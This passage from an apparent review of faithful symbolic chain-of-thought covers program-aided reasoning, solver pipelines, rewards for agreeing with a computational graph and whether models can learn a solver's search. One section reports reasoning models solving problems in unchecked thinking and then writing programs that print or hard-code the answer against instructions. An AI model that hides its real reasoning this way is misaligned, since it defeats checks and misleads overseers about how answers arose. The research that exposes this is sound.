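Lyu and colleagues measured how much the interpreter contributes by removing it. OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on code, wrote the same kind of chain but then had to state the answer itself. On the word problems in GSM8K, accuracy fell from 72.3 to 21.5 percent, hardly better than the 19.6 percent it scored with no chain. The code was usually good enough to produce the right answer, but it listed calculations without their results, so the model had to do all of them at once. On a set of household tasks for a robot, where each step of the chain corresponds to part of the answer, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without the external program.

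### Where the guarantee stops

Execution guarantees only that the answer follows from the code. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage is "still opaque", since nothing shows why the model wrote one line of code and not another. The guarantee doesn't cover the English comments either, because the interpreter ignores them. A comment could describe one calculation while the code below it performs another.

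The solver does not correct translation errors. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote the constraint Dan > Eve, which the solver would have followed exactly. A bad chain can also produce a right answer. Codex correctly answered yes when asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its chain wrongly included Afghanistan and India in Pakistan. Lyu and colleagues had people read chains that ended in right answers. The readers judged more than 90 percent of the arithmetic chains correct, but only 66.7 percent of those for StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions are easier to answer correctly by luck.

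Malformed text stops the program. *LINC* reports syntax errors in 13 percent of GPT-4's translations, 24 percent of GPT-3.5's and 38 percent of those by StarCoder+, a smaller open model. The most common error was using one symbol in two incompatible ways, as in Summer(July4) and Loves(Alex, Summer), where Summer is first a predicate and then an object.

The guarantee doesn't apply when the solver can't run the formulas, because Pan and colleagues' system then falls back on an ordinary chain of thought. On the law school admission questions in AR-LSAT, only 32.6 percent of GPT-4's translations ran, and 60.0 percent of those gave the right answer. The solver therefore supplied about 20 of the system's 43 percentage points, and ordinary chains produced more than half of its right answers.

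*LINC* has the model translate each problem ten times, discards the translations that fail, and takes the most common answer from the rest. This reduces the effect of any one mistake, but it also means that no single set of formulas determines the answer. Correcting one translation could leave the majority answer unchanged.

A newer system, *SymbolLKG* (2026), sends error messages back to the model until the code executes or time runs out. Its paper describes the result as "a rigorous formal proof", but the proof can apply only to the formulas. Zhang and colleagues' planning experiments showed how often a solver can accept a specification that describes the wrong problem.

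### Programs that already contain the answer

With a reasoning model, the formal text may contain no reasoning. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a seating problem. Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. The model is supposed to write a program that searches for a seating, but it could find one in its thinking and then write a program that only prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3".

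This program satisfies the equation above because changing the printed text changes the answer. However, the model did the reasoning in its thinking, where no program checked it, and the seating may not have come from the written part of that thinking.

Amonkar and colleagues examined 2,000 outputs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B on scheduling, planning and logic puzzles. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program. In 85 percent of cases, they at least partly solved the problem in their thinking anyway, usually reaching a complete answer. Most of the programs then computed the answer again from the problem's conditions. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163, or 9 percent, took something from the earlier solution:

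- 47 printed a finished answer.
- 88 computed an answer but had some of the decisions already written in.
- 28 searched, but in an order chosen to find the earlier answer.

These counts come from a language model's judgements, which agreed with the reference labels in at least 90 percent of the cases checked.

When the thinking had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, while 32 percent of the 84 independent programs were. When the thinking had reached the right answer, every program that printed it passed, so testing only the output couldn't distinguish printing from a real search.

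Warnings in the prompt reduced the solving by only about a quarter, but hiding the details reduced the amount of solving in the thinking by 97 percent on two scheduling tasks, with no loss of accuracy. Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and gave the program the real values only when it ran. A model that can't see the times can't choose a meeting time in advance. It's hard to see how this would work for a logic puzzle. The answer to the hawk puzzle depends only on its logical structure, which the model would still need to see in order to translate the puzzle, even if placeholders replaced "hawk" and "land".

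### Rewarding agreement with a graph

Somov and colleagues' preference training, which taught models to follow an edited structure, had uneven results. A group that includes Somov has since tried a more elaborate form of training. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to write their reasoning as a computational graph. Each node in the graph is either a number or an operation on earlier nodes. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. In simplified notation, the model might write

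```
april = 48
two   = 2
may   = april / two
total = april + may
ANSWER: 72
```

A program can run this graph and get 72. In the main experiments, the program's result was the answer, as in Lyu and colleagues' system, and the model didn't state one itself. In separate experiments, Senatorov and colleagues had the model state an answer too, to find out whether it relied on the graph.

The models first learned to imitate reference graphs. For arithmetic, GPT-4o wrote these graphs, and the researchers kept those that gave the right answer. The last node also had to be an operation, so that a graph couldn't simply contain the answer as a number. Next came reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and training made the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. For arithmetic problems with a stated answer, the reward was the sum of five parts:

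| What the reward measures | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the graph | 2 if valid | −2 if invalid |
| Result of running the graph | 3 if right | 1 if within 10% and 0.5 if within 20%; otherwise −0.5, or −1.5 if it can't run and −2 if there is no valid graph |
| Overlap with the reference graph | 1 for each matching value | −1.5 if the graph is empty, −2 if invalid |
| Stated answer | 3 if right | −0.5 if wrong, −2 if missing |
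| Agreement between the stated answer and the graph's result | 3 if they match | −0.5 if they differ, −1.5 if the graph can't run, −2 if either is missing |

For logic puzzles, the model earned rewards for using the same facts and steps as a reference proof.

The agreement reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose Natalia's graph gives 60 when the correct answer is 72. If the model copies the 60, it gets the full 3 points for agreement and loses 0.5 for the wrong answer. If it reaches 72 by a shortcut that bypasses the graph, it gets 3 points for the correct answer and loses 0.5 for disagreement. Both total 2.5, so the reward favours copying the graph's result only to the extent that the shortcut is unreliable, and it gives a model with a perfect shortcut no incentive to stop using it.

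### What agreement cost

These are the results for Qwen3-4B, the largest of the four models. "Graph" is the percentage of problems where running the graph gave the right answer, and "stated" is the percentage where the model wrote the right answer. The prompted model received two examples and no training.

| Test set | Prompted: graph | Prompted: stated | Imitation only: graph | Imitation only: stated | Full training: graph | Full training: stated |
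|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 14 | 89 | 17 | 18 | 29 | 30 |
| iGSM | 5 | 57 | 55 | 55 | 68 | 68 |
| ProofWriter | 83 | 92 | 87 | 94 | 99 | 98 |
| GSM8K+ | 11 | 21 | 43 | 0.5 | 44 | 0.2 |

On MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, the prompted model stated the right answer to 89 percent of the problems, but its graph gave the right answer to only 14 percent. For at least 75 percent of the problems, therefore, the model stated a right answer that didn't come from the graph. Full training almost eliminated the difference between the two scores, but mainly because the accuracy of the stated answers fell by 59 points.

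Accuracy had already fallen to 18 percent with imitation alone, so the agreement reward didn't cause this loss. The format is a more likely cause. Another copy of Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning to reason in prose, got 85 percent right. Much of the work in a competition problem is deciding what to calculate, and a graph limited to numbers and six arithmetic operations can't express that reasoning.

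After full training, Qwen's stated answer on MATH matched the result of its graph only 69 percent of the time, even though the two had similar accuracy, with scores of 29 and 30. That is still much better than the prompted model's 15 percent match rate.

Training worked much better on iGSM, the generated arithmetic problems, and on the logic puzzles in ProofWriter. The graphs and the stated answers both became more accurate, and on iGSM the two matched 90 percent of the time. In the main experiments, where a program ran the graph, Qwen solved 66 percent of the iGSM problems, compared with 65 percent after imitation training on ordinary prose chains. On ProofWriter, it got the whole proof right 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent. Solutions to these problems consist of explicit steps that a graph can represent in full.

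Senatorov and colleagues suggest that memorization also explains part of the difference. As a sign of memorization, they checked whether a model became less confident about a problem's text after being shown another problem from the same test set. For Qwen, this happened with 45.9 percent of MATH problems, 0.3 percent of ProofWriter problems and none of the iGSM problems. The figure for MATH was 14.9 percent in an older model whose training data predates MATH. Memorized solutions would help a model that answers in prose more than one that has to write a graph. This explanation doesn't make the graphs any more accurate, however.

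The researchers also repeated the edit test from *Breaking the Chain*, in which the stated answer has to match the graph both before and after an edit. On iGSM, the average pass rate across the four models rose from 2 percent with prompting to 48 percent with full training. It rose from 2 to 40 percent on MATH and from 29 to 52 percent on ProofWriter. Training made the answers depend more on the graphs, but the models still failed the test in about half of cases or more.

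For GSM8K+, Senatorov and colleagues gave the arithmetic signs in ordinary word problems new meanings so that memorization wouldn't help. For example, a + b might mean the sum minus 2. After full training, Qwen's graphs gave the right answer under the new rules 44 percent of the time, but its stated answers were almost never right, even though the reward encouraged the two to agree. Instead, 42 percent of its stated answers were right for the original problems.

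They conclude that the model was recalling memorized answers. But it may have relied on its graph and done ordinary arithmetic, ignoring the new rules. Such a model would state the original answer whenever its graph was right, which is about 44 percent of the time, close to the 42 percent observed. Comparing the stated answer to each problem with the result of running the same graph with ordinary arithmetic would help settle this.

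### Can a model learn a solver's search?

A developer could also try to train the model to reason like a solver, so that it writes valid steps and derives its answer from them. Patel (2026) tried this in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, using nine kinds of puzzles from a public competition. Patel wrote programs to solve the puzzles, turned the programs' steps into text, and trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on that text.

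The model learned four of the tasks to about 99 percent accuracy. They included converting numbers to Roman numerals and converting units, where each step follows directly from the ones before.

The model could not learn cryptarithms, in which symbols stand for digits. It receives a few equations in symbols and must work out the digits, what the operators mean, and sometimes whether the numbers are written backwards. Patel's program tries an assignment of digits, abandons it when it contradicts an equation, and tries another. It solves 71 percent of the puzzles. Patel tried eleven ways of writing this search as a chain of thought, and none of the trained models scored above 7 percent.

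The arithmetic in the chains was at least 97 percent correct. The errors were in the verdicts, where the model keeps or drops a possibility. Only 16 to 57 percent of the verdicts, depending on the type of step, followed from the calculations on the same line. In one line, the model needed a product ending in 4. It correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, but then concluded that nothing matched and dropped the possibility. Patel calls this "verdict-as-token", meaning that the model learned to write the usual phrase without basing it on the evidence.

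Two further experiments suggest that the search itself was the obstacle. When the prompt revealed which symbol stood for which digit, accuracy rose from 3 to 57 percent, but revealing half of the symbols gave only 5 percent. That experiment had just 42 test puzzles, though the difference is large. In a task that required finding the rule that transforms eight-bit strings, handwritten chains produced about 5 percent accuracy. Training on the model's own successful solutions, which contained searches it could carry out, raised accuracy from 53 to 68 percent.

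The competition's winners avoided the problem by removing most of the search from the chain. They computed a catalogue of 4,205 equation patterns with their possible solutions and trained the model to memorize it. In the chain, the model then only had to recall the possible solutions and check them against the other equations.

Patel's title is too general. The small models that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on mazes learned to write a valid search, at least for corridor mazes, though their traces kept an explicit record of the places left to explore. Patel also limited replies to 7,680 tokens, which may be too short for a long search, and tested only one family of puzzles at length. The results still show that training on formal chains risks teaching a model to write something that looks like an elimination step without making a valid deduction.

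### Solver, trained constraint or plain chain?

| | A solver computes the answer | Training rewards agreement | The model writes a plain symbolic chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer depends on the formal text | Always, when the text runs and there is no fallback | More often than without training | Not guaranteed |
| Valid steps | Guaranteed, apart from bugs | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Correct translation | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed, but the model can still refer to the English |
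| Main costs | Failures to run, missing common knowledge, sometimes a very long search | Reference solutions, training time, lower accuracy when the format doesn't suit the problem | Long replies and mistakes that nothing flags |

A solver is the best choice when the rules are explicit and a wrong answer is worse than no answer. On FOLIO, GPT-4 with *LINC* was right 93 percent of the time when it answered True or False, compared with 81 percent for ordinary chains. But it found only 60 percent of the True and False answers, compared with 75 percent for ordinary chains, because *LINC*'s translations often lost a fact that the proof needed. Search can also grow exponentially with the complexity of the problem, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes.

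Rewarding agreement between the answer and the graph has limited use, because a program has to run the graph to calculate the reward. A developer who can run the graph during training can usually run it afterwards too, and use the program's result instead of an answer from the model. That result would always match the graph. Training is still useful for improving the graphs, and on iGSM it raised their accuracy from 5 to 68 percent.

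A plain symbolic chain is easier to set up and handles unstated common knowledge better, but a person or another program still has to check it.

Developers can also run a solver and an ordinary chain on the same problem and compare the answers. *LINC* reports that GPT-4 answered 72.5 percent of 182 FOLIO problems correctly with the prover and 75.3 percent with ordinary chains. The two methods mostly made different mistakes. Both were wrong on only 21 problems, 16 of which were ambiguous or faulty. When the two gave the same answer, it was therefore right at least 84 percent of the time. When they differed, someone would have to read the formulas and the chain to find which was wrong.
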